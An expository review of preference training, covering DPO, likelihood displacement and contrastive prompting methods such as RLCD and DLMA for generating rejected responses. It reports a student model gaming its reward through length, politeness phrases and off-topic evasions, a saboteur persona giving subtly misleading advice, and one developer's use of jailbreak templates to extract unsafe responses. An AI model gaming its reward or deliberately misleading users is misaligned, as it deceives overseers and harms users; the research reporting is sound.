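# Contrastive prompting and weaker models as sources of rejected responses in preference training

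## How preference training uses a rejected response

In preference training, developers train a language model (the student) on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Each pair has a chosen response and a rejected response, and training makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers use preference training to make models more helpful, teach them to refuse dangerous requests, and improve their mathematics and programming.

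Developers usually find the rejected response by sampling several answers and asking people, or another model, which is worse. It is cheaper to make a worse answer on purpose, either by prompting a model to behave badly or by using a weaker model. How well this works depends on how the training algorithm uses the rejected response.

### From imitation to comparison

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Supervised fine-tuning, which normally comes before preference training, uses only good answers and makes each of their tokens more probable. Because the model learns to imitate those answers, this training can make it worse if it already writes better ones.

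Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that fine-tuning a model on only the better answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs, can make it worse. They first removed answers from models as strong as the ones they were training. Supervised fine-tuning on the better answer of each remaining pair lowered the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Preference training on the same pairs, which added only the worse answers, raised the score slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5.

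The older way of using pairs starts with a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. For one pair, its training loss is −log σ(score of chosen − score of rejected), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. In reinforcement learning, the student then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, is the best-known example. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, so a single prompt could yield up to 36 pairs. The rejected responses help train the reward model,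 but the student never trains on them directly.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty has a known best solution: take the starting model and multiply the probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets how costly drift is. Solving that equation for the reward expresses it through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A comparison of two answers to one prompt needs only the difference between their rewards, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), here for a single pair:

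$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. The student is π_θ, and the reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the student from before preference training. The first logarithm measures how much more probable the chosen response has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected response. Their difference, multiplied by β, is the reward margin m. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a common variant that divides each logarithm by the length of its response, which reduces the influence of long responses.

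DPO requires no sampling during training, and developers still rely on it. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models for Japanese and English trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, without reinforcement learning.

### Why a pair's influence fades

Each training step moves the student in the direction that raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The size of the step for a given pair is proportional to a weight, σ(−m), which depends on the margin alone:

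| Reward margin m | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 |

Before the first step the student and the reference model are identical, so every pair starts at margin 0 and weight 0.5, whatever the quality of its two answers. The margin then grows faster for some pairs than for others. With β at 0.1, a margin of 4 requires the two logarithms to move apart by 40. For two answers of 200 tokens each, that takes a change of only about 10% in the probability of each token. If some obvious feature sets the rejected response apart, the student can reach that margin early, and the pair then adds almost nothing to later steps. A large margin shows that the student has separated the two answers, but not which feature it used to do so.

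Rafailov and colleagues found that without the weight, the method could make the model degenerate. But if most of the data pushes the student one way and a mislabelled pair pushes it the other, the margin on the mislabelled pair goes negative and its weight rises towards 1, so DPO updates the student most strongly on the pairs with wrong labels.

### When both responses lose probability

The loss depends only on the difference between two logarithms. As Lambert points out in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, the student can therefore lower the loss by making both responses less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. Suppose β is 0.1, and the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 10 while that of the rejected response falls by 50. The margin is then 4 and the loss is close to zero, but the student is now about 22,000 times less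 likely to write the chosen response word for word.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement and looked at where the lost probability goes. It may go to paraphrases of the chosen response, which does no harm, or to responses that mean the opposite. In their simplest experiment, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained probability.

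In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe request from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ranked refusals above compliance. The model was already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of requests both answers were refusals, and the training data ranked one refusal above another. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training was meant only to make the model refuse unsafe requests.

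Razin and colleagues argue that the more similar the two answers are in the model's internal representations, the more training against the rejected response also lowers the probability of the chosen one. They scored pairs by this similarity and trained on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The probability of chosen responses fell most for the most similar pairs and rose for the least similar. The number of characters that differed between the answers did not predict these changes. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers, training no longer reduced refusals.

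Ordinary preference data contains many such pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) gives one in which both answers are the single word "Female." and another in which the answers differ mainly in whether they call a character the protagonist. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on about 93,000 pairs of summaries, and after one pass a significant share of the chosen summaries had become much less probable. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of displacement to outlier tokens, so a steep fall in a whole answer's probability need not mean that every word in it has become less likely.

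### Where pairs usually come from

Developers usually sample several answers to one prompt and rank them. The data is on-policy if the student wrote the answers and off-policy if they came from another model or an existing dataset. People did the ranking for InstructGPT, but most developers now use a judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. *Thomson* (2026) describes a typical pipeline, in which several open models answer each prompt and a judge compares the answers in pairs. The top answer becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is the runner-up or, to keep some of the data on-policy, the student's own answer if it ranked third or lower.

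Asking a judge to pick the rejected response works badly when the candidates are about equally good. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which LLaMA-7B wrote two answers to a user who wanted to smear someone. Both answers help the user do so, and neither is clearly better. The judge still preferred one by 0.577 to 0.422, a stronger preference than it gave on roughly 60% of the pairs.

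People have the same difficulty, though less severely. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a project on European financial regulation, three judges scored two 70-billion-parameter models' answers to 2,134 questions. All three preferred the same answer on 40.2% of the questions, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Requiring that at least one judge also see a clear difference left 359 pairs, or 17%.

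Many developers do not filter so strictly. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, found that the two scores differ by less than one point in about half of UltraFeedback's pairs. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, expect real preference data to contain reversed, weak and ambiguous labels, all of which can push the student the wrong way. Curci and colleagues cite work showing that length, formatting and resemblance to the judge's own writing can also sway the verdict, and these biases matter most when the two responses are close in quality.

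### Making the worse answer on purpose

Contrastive prompting generates the chosen and rejected responses from different prompts. Yang and colleagues wrote a positive and a negative version of each prompt, such as one asking for a harmless reply and one asking for a harmful reply, and took one answer from each. The answer to the positive prompt becomes the chosen response, and the answer to the negative prompt becomes the rejected one.

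A second method has a larger model write the chosen response and a smaller model write the rejected one, on the assumption that the smaller model is usually worse. Geng and colleagues used this method.

Developers can also sample the rejected response from a degraded copy of the model that produces the preferred one, for example a copy with damaged weights or one whose training was stopped early. Because the two models are closely related, their responses should differ less in ways unrelated to quality.

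All three methods use source labels, which record the prompt or model that produced each answer, so no judge reads the text. This saves money. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's judgements cost about $10,000 in one open recipe, Tülu 3. Source labels also remove the judge's biases, but any consistent difference between the two sources introduces a new bias. Their value depends on correct labels, a large enough quality gap between the two answers to be useful, and rejected responses that resemble real mistakes.

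Preference training needs correct labels. Labelling responses by the prompt or model that produced them assumes that one source gives better responses than the other, and this assumption can fail for a whole dataset. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) sampled two answers per prompt with an instruction to be extremely detailed and two without it, and labelled the detailed answers positive. When a judge scored the answers, the detailed ones scored lower. More often, the assumption fails on single prompts. *PORT* (2024), which used a small model to write wrong steps in mathematical reasoning, warns that such a model may well write a valid step.

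The quality gap between the two responses also has to be a useful size. Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into three groups by score difference and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each. The wider the gap, the better the resulting model did on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness. That result covers the gaps found in ordinary data, where the worse answer is still a sincere attempt. A deliberately bad answer can create a much wider gap, at which the fading weight becomes a concern. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they get more accurate labels by using pairs further from the boundary between good and bad, even though examples near that boundary are normally the most useful for training a classifier.

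Huang and Goyal (2025) argue in *DCRM* that the chosen and rejected responses should differ greatly in what the developer wants to teach and little in anything else, such as length or formatting. Choosing which models or prompts produce the responses controls these differences only loosely. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) separates the difference in ability between two models from the difference between two particular answers. A developer who picks a weaker model to write the rejected response directly sets only the difference in ability.

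Finally, the rejected response must sufficiently resemble the student's real mistakes. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) notes that off-policy pairs can contain errors the student would never make, and lowering the probability of something the student almost never writes may barely change its behaviour. *CroCo* (2026) offers some support. When EuroLLM-9B trained on answers from a different model, its scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly, a much weaker result than when it trained on its own answers. However, both responses in each pair came from the other model, so the result can't be attributed specifically to the rejected ones.

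In experiments reported in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), wrong answers from smaller models were more useful than the student's own, contrary to the idea that a student learns most from its own failures. Cai, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a student's own wrong answers can be too close to the right answer to offer much contrast. The more a rejected response resembles the student's normal work, the harder it also is to ensure a clear gap in quality and to label the pair correctly.

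## First trials of contrastive prompting

Yang and colleagues, at Meta AI and the University of California, tested contrastive prompting in 2023 under the name reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation (RLCD). They wanted to make a language model more harmless or more helpful without human labels or a stronger model to learn from. Two methods already did this. One has a judge label pairs of responses, and the other trains a model to imitate its own responses to a positive prompt. RLCD combines the response pairs of the first method with the altered prompt of the second.

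### The methods RLCD built on

*Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, introduced judge labelling for harmlessness. A model answers the same prompt twice. A judge then reads the conversation, both answers and a written principle, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful response, and answers a multiple-choice question about which is better. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each comparison. They used the judge's probabilities for the two options as the label, so a close call might count as 0.55 against 0.45. This worked much better than rounding the label to 1 and 0. A reward model learns from the labels and is then used for reinforcement learning. The approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

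Context distillation uses only a positive prompt, so there is no rejected response. A developer adds an instruction such as "harmless", collects the responses, and uses supervised fine-tuning to make the model respond that way without the instruction.

In a conference talk, Yang and colleagues illustrated the difference with a user who complains that Joe is annoying. In the judge-labelling example, the assistant says in one answer that it doesn't know much about Joe, and in the other it asks the user to say more. The judge scores the two answers almost equally, at 0.47 and 0.53. In the RLCD example, the model writes one reply when prompted to be harmless and another when prompted to be harmful. The harmless reply sympathises and suggests that Joe may be having a bad day, while the harmful one insults him.

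Two months earlier, *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) had already labelled responses by their source, ranking them by the size of the model that wrote them and by the number and quality of the examples in its prompt. In its tests, a 7-billion-parameter model with a carefully designed prompt wrote better responses than a 30-billion-parameter model with an ordinary one.

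### How RLCD makes a pair

RLCD starts from a conversation that stops where the assistant should reply. Yang and colleagues used LLaMA, a family of open models trained only to continue text, so the words just before the reply served as an instruction. They inserted a short description in parentheses before the colon that opens the assistant's turn. The positive prompt might include "(harmless, helpful response)" and the negative prompt "(harmful, unhelpful response)".

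For harmlessness, they wrote a pair of descriptions for each of Anthropic's 16 principles and drew one pair at random for each conversation. Some pairs describe the response, such as "(ethical response)" and "(toxic response)", and others describe the speaker, such as "(simulating a very kind person)" and "(simulating a really evil person)". For helpfulness, they used only one pair.

Yang and colleagues also labelled the assistant's earlier turns with the opposite description, to increase the contrast between the two new responses. In the positive prompt, the earlier replies might be labelled "(unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response)", and only the new reply has the good label.

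The two responses are labeled by source. A reward model, a fine-tuned copy of LLaMA-7B, is trained on the pairs, and the student is then trained with reinforcement learning.

Yang and colleagues say the positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to produce the wanted attribute, but the two should otherwise look as similar as possible. If one prompt were also more formal, its responses might be too, and the reward model could learn to reward formality. In practice they recommend focusing on similarity, because even a few words in brackets changed the responses a great deal.

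Their prompts don't always follow this rule. One pair contrasts "(politically correct response)" with "(racist, sexist, socially biased response)", which differ in more than one word. Several descriptions combine harmlessness with helpfulness and honesty, so the rejected response may be worse in several ways. The prompts for their third task, writing story outlines, follow the rule even less closely. One negative prompt begins the reply by announcing an outline on a slightly different topic.

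The descriptions also do not control how much worse the rejected response will be. Yang and colleagues suggest that *PREADD* (2023), a method for adjusting the influence of a prompt, could help. It multiplies the change a prompt makes to each token's log-probability by a constant. A constant of 1 gives ordinary prompting, a larger one strengthens the effect, and a negative one reverses it. Yang and colleagues did not try it with RLCD.

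### How RLCD compared with the older methods

The student was always LLaMA-7B. The training responses came from either LLaMA-7B or the larger LLaMA-30B. For judge labelling, the model that wrote the responses also judged them.

The trials covered three tasks. The harmlessness task used conversations that often contained offensive requests, and the helpfulness task used requests for information or advice. Each of these two tasks had slightly over 40,000 training conversations, drawn from Anthropic's data. The outline task used 40,000 story premises from the internet.

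For each comparison between two methods, human raters scored 200 pairs of outputs on an eight-point scale, and GPT-4 picked the better output in 1,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues converted the human scores so that the two methods' averages add up to 9, which makes 4.5 a tie. The table gives RLCD's average human score, followed by the percentage of pairs in which GPT-4 picked RLCD's output.

| Quality compared | Against judge labelling, 7B data | Against judge labelling, 30B data | Against context distillation, 7B data | Against context distillation, 30B data |
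|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62; 84.8% | 4.71; 60.3% | 4.51; 69.7% | 4.80; 64.5% |
| Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | 4.64; 71.0% | 4.50; 55.3% | 4.69; 67.7% | 4.88; 69.3% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88; 85.4% | 4.51; 47.8% | 5.73; 89.5% | 5.72; 74.9% |
| Story outlines | 5.97; 78.5% | 4.76; 35.9% | 5.67; 71.8% | 5.78; 62.2% |

With data from the 7B model, RLCD beat judge labelling on all three tasks. It also clearly beat context distillation on helpfulness and outlines, but human raters rated the two almost equally on harmlessness (4.51 against 4.49). The comparison with context distillation can't show how much the rejected responses contributed, because RLCD also used reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning.

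With data from the 30B model, most of RLCD's advantage over judge labelling disappeared. Human raters still rated RLCD equal or slightly better. GPT-4 was almost evenly split on helpfulness (47.8%, within sampling error of a tie), but it preferred judge labelling on outlines by 64.1% to 35.9%.

That conflict between GPT-4 and the human raters remains unresolved. They agreed on only 59% of the outlines that both assessed in this comparison, while random choices would agree on about half. Yang and colleagues suggest that agreement fell because both methods already produced good outputs. A preference for longer text doesn't explain GPT-4's verdict, since RLCD's outlines averaged 139 tokens and those from judge labelling averaged 89.

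Part of the change came from judge labelling, which improved with a better judge, but some of RLCD's own results also got worse. GPT-4 preferred RLCD's outlines to those of the unmodified LLaMA-7B 76.0% of the time when the training data came from the 7B model, but only 55.7% of the time when it came from the 30B model. The average human score also fell, from 6.02 to 5.03.

Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a separate reward model, which they trained on Anthropic's human preferences and did not use in the main experiments. The average helpfulness score for judge labelling rose from 0.06 with 7B data to 0.91 with 30B data, while the score for RLCD fell from 0.98 to 0.80. Generating the training responses with a more capable model therefore did not reliably produce a better student. They used the same prompts at both sizes, and suggest a weaker contrast for larger models, based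 on their mathematical model of label accuracy.

### How fair the comparison was

At 7B, RLCD beat a poor judge. Yang and colleagues tested the reward models on 2,000 pairs with human labels. The model trained on the 7B judge's harmlessness labels matched the human labels only 35.6% of the time, well below chance, while RLCD's matched them 52.4% of the time, barely above chance. The judge may have done so badly because a small model asked which response is "less harmful" responds to the word "harmful" and picks the worse one.

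Anthropic's researchers had used models of up to 52 billion parameters and put worked examples in the judge's prompt. Yang and colleagues left the examples out of their main trial so that neither method would have any. When they added Anthropic's examples, the 7B judge still did badly, and GPT-4 preferred RLCD for harmlessness 80.2% of the time. At 30B, the judge with examples produced the more harmless student, by 57.9% to 42.1%, but RLCD won on helpfulness, 56.9% to 43.1%.

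The harmless student answered many different messages with nearly the same apology and an offer to ask questions, even when a user merely mentioned having flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta. Yang and colleagues suspect that the examples, which dealt only with harmlessness, overrode the request to be helpful.

RLCD's lead also shrank when some human labels were available. At 7B, GPT-4 preferred RLCD on helpfulness by 85.4% to 14.6% without human labels, and by 55.8% to 44.2% when human-labelled pairs made up 20% of the data for both methods.

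### Which part of RLCD helped

RLCD differs from judge labelling in both the responses and the labels. To separate the two effects, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's responses but had the judge relabel them. In another test, they gave the judge-based method RLCD's positive prompt for both responses, to check whether the better prompt alone explained the gain. They also rounded the judge's labels to 1 or 0, since RLCD's labels only take those values. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred standard RLCD to each alternative.

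| Quality compared | RLCD's responses relabelled by the judge, 7B | RLCD's responses relabelled by the judge, 30B | Judge labelling with the positive prompt, 7B | Judge labelling with rounded labels, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 85.3% |
| Helpfulness on harmlessness prompts | 75.8% | 53.2% | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% | 89.9% | 87.5% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% | 81.0% | 71.3% |

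At 7B, RLCD lost its advantage when the judge's labels replaced the source labels on the same responses. The student trained on the relabelled data lost to standard RLCD about as heavily as the ordinary judge-labelled student had. LLaMA-7B was more reliable at writing a better and a worse response on request than at judging which of two responses was better.

At 30B the relabelled data was competitive with RLCD, and on outlines it was better. These results closely match those for ordinary judge labelling at 30B, where GPT-4 preferred RLCD 47.8% of the time on helpfulness and 35.9% on outlines. Yang and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of judge-labelled data directly, but the match suggests that the greater contrast between responses added little once the judge was good enough to label them.

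Neither the positive prompt nor rounding fixed judge labelling. RLCD's gain at 7B therefore seems to come from labelling each response by which of two deliberately different prompts produced it. This is a strong reason to use source labels when the only available judge is weak, but good judges are now usually available, which makes the reason much weaker.

### How many labels were wrong

Yang and colleagues checked the labels with their separate reward model, which was trained on human preferences. The figures below show how often it scored the chosen response above the rejected one.

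| Labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, 7B | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Source, 7B | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Judge, 30B | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Source, 30B | 0.60 | 0.74 |

Source labels were more accurate than the judge's in every case, but by this measure between 26% and 46% of them were wrong. The true error rate is probably lower, because the reward model also makes mistakes. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a harmlessness reward model on Anthropic's data, and it matched only 68% of the human labels it had not seen. If Yang and colleagues' model were equally accurate, and its mistakes were unrelated to RLCD's, an agreement of 0.54 would mean that about 61% of the source labels were correct, and 0.60 would mean about 78%, so more than a fifth of the harmlessness labels would still be wrong.

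Yang and colleagues published a random sample of their pairs, and mistakes are easy to find in it. In one pair, a user wants more ideas for nacho chips. The chosen response asks "What is your purpose?", while the rejected one suggests two kinds of chips. In another, a user asks how to vandalise a mailbox. The chosen response from LLaMA-30B says there are lots of ways it can help, though it can't give specific advice. The rejected response is muddled, but it scolds the user for not knowing right from wrong.

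That scolding response also contains the words "unethical", "immoral" and "illegal", which appear together in one of the negative descriptions. The model seems to have copied them from its instructions. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to penalise these words even in a good refusal.

In the samples, four of the five rejected helpfulness responses that LLaMA-30B produced from a negative prompt avoid the question. One tells a user looking for nacho chips that this isn't really a cooking app. Training against such responses can teach a student model to attempt an answer, but they contain few of the factual or reasoning errors that a model might make when it sincerely tries to answer. Five examples are too few to say how common these evasions were.

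An independent comparison found RLCD's pairs less useful than pairs picked by a reward model. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model they wanted to train and kept the two that a reward model scored highest and lowest. These pairs improved the reward model more than RLCD's released pairs did when each set was mixed with human-labelled data. Pace and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy labels and to differences between RLCD's responses and those the student writes during reinforcement learning. However, the test exaggerates those differences, because RLCD's released responses came from LLaMA, while the student was an 11-billion-parameter model from another family, T5.

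Pace and colleagues also tried to make contrasting summaries of Reddit posts by putting different adjectives in the prompt. They had to use a larger model, PaLM 2, because their own summarisation model did not respond to the adjectives. Contrastive prompting works only if the model follows the instruction to do well or badly.

### Side effects

In early experiments, Yang and colleagues' prompts often mentioned politeness, and the student quickly learned to begin most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry". This raised the student's reward and also made the responses slightly more harmless. The researchers removed many of the mentions of politeness, partly to keep the comparison with judge labelling fair.

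A second problem appeared when they used only descriptions about harmfulness, such as "(non-toxic response)" and "(toxic response)", and left out helpfulness. The student often gave replies unrelated to the conversation, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything harmful. When asked only about harmlessness, GPT-4 still preferred RLCD to judge labelling 80.3% of the time.

The student in the main harmlessness trial also repeated itself. In a 10,000-word sample of its responses, 66.4% of three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 94.7% for the unmodified LLaMA-7B. Yang and colleagues attribute this to repetitive wording in refusals, many of which were appropriate. With data from the 30B model, the figure rose to 91.2%.

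RLCD also made responses longer. On helpfulness, the student trained with 7B data averaged 118 tokens, compared with 79 for the unmodified model, 35 for judge labelling and 34 for context distillation. Yang and colleagues argue that longer answers may simply be more helpful. In their main example, a question about what Thomas Edison invented, context distillation gave "The light bulb", while RLCD gave a long paragraph that they present as clearly more comprehensive. But the paragraph wrongly credits Edison with inventing the video camera.

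Singhal and colleagues tested how much of the improvement was due to length. The chosen response was longer in 63.1% of RLCD's helpfulness pairs. They trained a reward model on these pairs and used it to train a LLaMA-7B model that had already learned to follow instructions. The average length of its responses grew from 59 tokens to 94, and a panel of simulated raters preferred them to the starting model's responses 63% of the time.

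They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave the highest reward to responses of 120 tokens. The resulting student won 64% of the time, as well as one trained with a reward model learned from RLCD's pairs had done, even though the formula contained no information about which response was better.

Singhal and colleagues also tested the longest of eight responses from the starting model. These responses averaged 117 tokens but won only 52% of the time, so the simulated raters were not simply choosing the longer text. Training for length must have changed the responses in other ways too, and the researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting kept the student from padding its answers with repetition.

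Balancing the data did little to remove the length bias. Singhal and colleagues dropped pairs until the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter, and by similar amounts. Within groups of responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Apart from the reversed labels on earlier turns, the two prompts had differed only in the word "helpful" or "unhelpful", so using similar prompts does not ensure that the responses differ only in quality.

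The reward model also predicted RLCD's labels on unseen helpfulness pairs with 80% accuracy. In Yang and colleagues' check, only 68% to 74% of those labels matched human preferences. Errors in the check may explain some of this gap, but such a gap would also appear if the reward model had learned to recognise which prompt produced a response.

### What the trial left open about DPO

Yang and colleagues used only reinforcement learning with a reward model, and suggested testing DPO later. The difference matters because DPO would train the student directly on the rejected responses, including any odd phrases copied from the negative prompt.

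Singhal and colleagues ran DPO on RLCD's helpfulness pairs. The student's implicit rewards identified the chosen response in 78% of unseen pairs, close to the reward model's 80%, and the average length of its responses rose from 59 tokens to 68. The experiment shows that DPO can learn RLCD's labels, but not whether it improves the student, because they did not report whether people or a judge preferred the new responses. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) later combined contrastive prompts with DPO, and had the model score its own responses because a positive prompt does not always produce the better response.

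## Later studies in which one model writes its own worse answers

RLCD offered no way to measure how much better one response in a pair was than the other. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* describes DLMA, a method that adds this measurement. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Apple generated pairs from positive and negative prompts, as Yang and colleagues had, then used the same two prompts to score the responses.

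### Scoring a pair with its own prompts

A language model can calculate the probability of any text, including text it has already written. For each response, the researchers calculated this probability twice, once after the positive prompt (p₊) and once after the negative prompt (p₋). With x as the user's request, the score of a pair is

$$R = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid p_+, x)}{\pi(y_c \mid p_-, x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid p_+, x)}{\pi(y_r \mid p_-, x)}$$

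The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen response is under the positive prompt than under the negative one. The second does the same for the rejected response. R is positive when the chosen response fits the positive prompt better than the rejected response does.

This measures quality only if the shift in each token's probability between the two contrasting prompts exactly matches how much that token improves the response. For example, if a user says they hate their teacher and the reply begins "That is", a prompt asking for ethical behaviour should make "not" more likely as the next word, and a prompt that sets ethics aside should make "good" more likely. Under this assumption, adding up the shifts gives the difference in quality between the two responses. The researchers concede that the assumption may be too strong. They expect it to hold mainly for text the model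 wrote itself, because such responses differ less in other ways.

Their tests support that limit. The table shows how often each method agreed with human labels on harmlessness, for pairs written by Llama 2 and for pairs from an existing dataset.

| Method | Llama 2's own pairs | Existing dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Score R, 7B | 79.4% | 51.0% |
| Score R, 13B | 80.4% | 53.6% |
| Judge, Llama 2 7B | 56.8% | 52.2% |
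| Judge, Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | 62.3% |
| Judge, GPT-4 | 87.4% | 85.2% |

Using the score, the 7B model was far more accurate on its own pairs than when it acted as a judge, and it was also more accurate than a judge ten times its size. On the existing dataset, the score was barely better than chance, so it is unlikely to work for checking pairs in which a different, weaker model wrote the rejected response.

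The score also reflects the size of the gap between the two responses to some extent. On one safety dataset, GPT-4 preferred the response to the positive prompt in 35% of pairs with a score between 0 and 10, and in 80% of pairs with a score above 30. GPT-4 could rate two responses equally, so the other 65% of the low-scoring pairs may include ties as well as wrong labels. A developer could use the score to discard doubtful pairs or to select pairs whose gap falls within a chosen range.

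But R is an imperfect measure of quality. It adds up differences over every token, so long responses can reach extreme scores more easily. An average difference of 0.1 per token comes to 20 over 200 tokens. Words copied from the negative prompt also raise the score. In one published pair, which scored 29.9, the rejected response tells a user how to break up a marriage and says "as an AI I am able to generate content", which closely follows the wording of one of the negative prompts. The advice is harmful, but the copied words would have raised the score even if the advice had been harmless.

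### How much the score helped

DLMA keeps the low-scoring pairs and uses R to change how strongly DPO trains on each one. It limits R to between −40 and 40, multiplies it by 0.2, and subtracts the result from the reward margin m in the loss. The weight of a pair becomes σ(0.2R − m). At a margin of 4, a pair with a score of 30 has a weight of 0.88, compared with 0.02 in ordinary DPO. Pairs with a large measured gap therefore influence the student for longer.

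A negative score reduces a pair's weight but doesn't reverse its label. When a user asked for the easiest way to make someone cry, the model's answer under the positive prompt was to tell the person you never loved them, and its answer under the negative prompt was to cut onions. The pair scored −6, so it starts with a weight of 0.23 instead of 0.5, but training still favours the crueller answer.

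The researchers compared DLMA with RLCD and with altered versions of their own method, using Llama 2 7B as the student and GPT-4 as the judge. These are the results on the safety dataset.

| DLMA compared with | DLMA wins | DLMA loses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | 43% | 25% | 32% |
| DLMA with one prompt for both responses | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| DLMA without the score | 30% | 17% | 53% |
| DLMA with reinforcement learning instead of DPO | 42% | 15% | 43% |
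| DPO on human-labelled pairs | 45% | 34% | 21% |

Contrastive prompts made the largest difference. Without the score, the method is DPO on source labels, and this version tied with full DLMA more than half the time. The score helped, but switching from reinforcement learning to DPO appears to have helped more, so the score alone can't explain DLMA's lead over RLCD.

Repeating the process on the trained student brought smaller gains. On the same dataset, the second round beat the first by 33% to 23%, and the third beat the second by 21% to 18%.

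### When a model won't behave badly on request

The students in these experiments were base models with basic instruction training. Most current chat models also have safety training, which can make them refuse a negative prompt or exaggerate the bad behaviour. If the model refuses, both responses in the pair are acceptable. If it exaggerates, the rejected response is so easy to tell apart from the chosen one that the student may learn little about subtler faults.

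There seem to be no published measurements of how often safety-trained models do either when generating preference pairs. Some developers evidently don't rely on a plain request. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports using jailbreak templates, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, to generate the unsafe rejected responses in its safety data. It also reports using a classifier to confirm that the responses were harmful.

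The closest measurement of exaggeration comes from fictional role-play. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models of the time to play 800 characters, divided equally among moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. A judge deducted points whenever a model acted out of character. The average score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Among the villains' traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness led to the largest deductions.

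In one scene, two scheming rulers are supposed to manipulate each other. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6 wrote a tense exchange in which the rulers try to outwit each other. If models behave similarly when asked for bad answers, developers will get many openly hostile answers but few plausible, misleading ones, which would make more realistic negatives.

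Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but they compared different models rather than the same model before and after it. They also told the models to act as experts performing a role, partly to avoid refusals, so the scores show little about how often a model would refuse a negative prompt.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained small models to adopt 11 personas, including a saboteur that gives plausible but misleading advice. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the training answers with a description of the persona in its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). When it was prompted to be the saboteur, many of its answers to ordinary questions were subtly wrong.

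In this case the wrong answers were the chosen responses, and they lowered accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's score on ARC Challenge, a test of science questions, fell from 59.2% to 41.9%. With a loving persona it fell only to 58.4%. A second training stage, on text the student wrote in character, may have contributed to the drop. The experiment also doesn't show how often GLM 4.5 Air refused.

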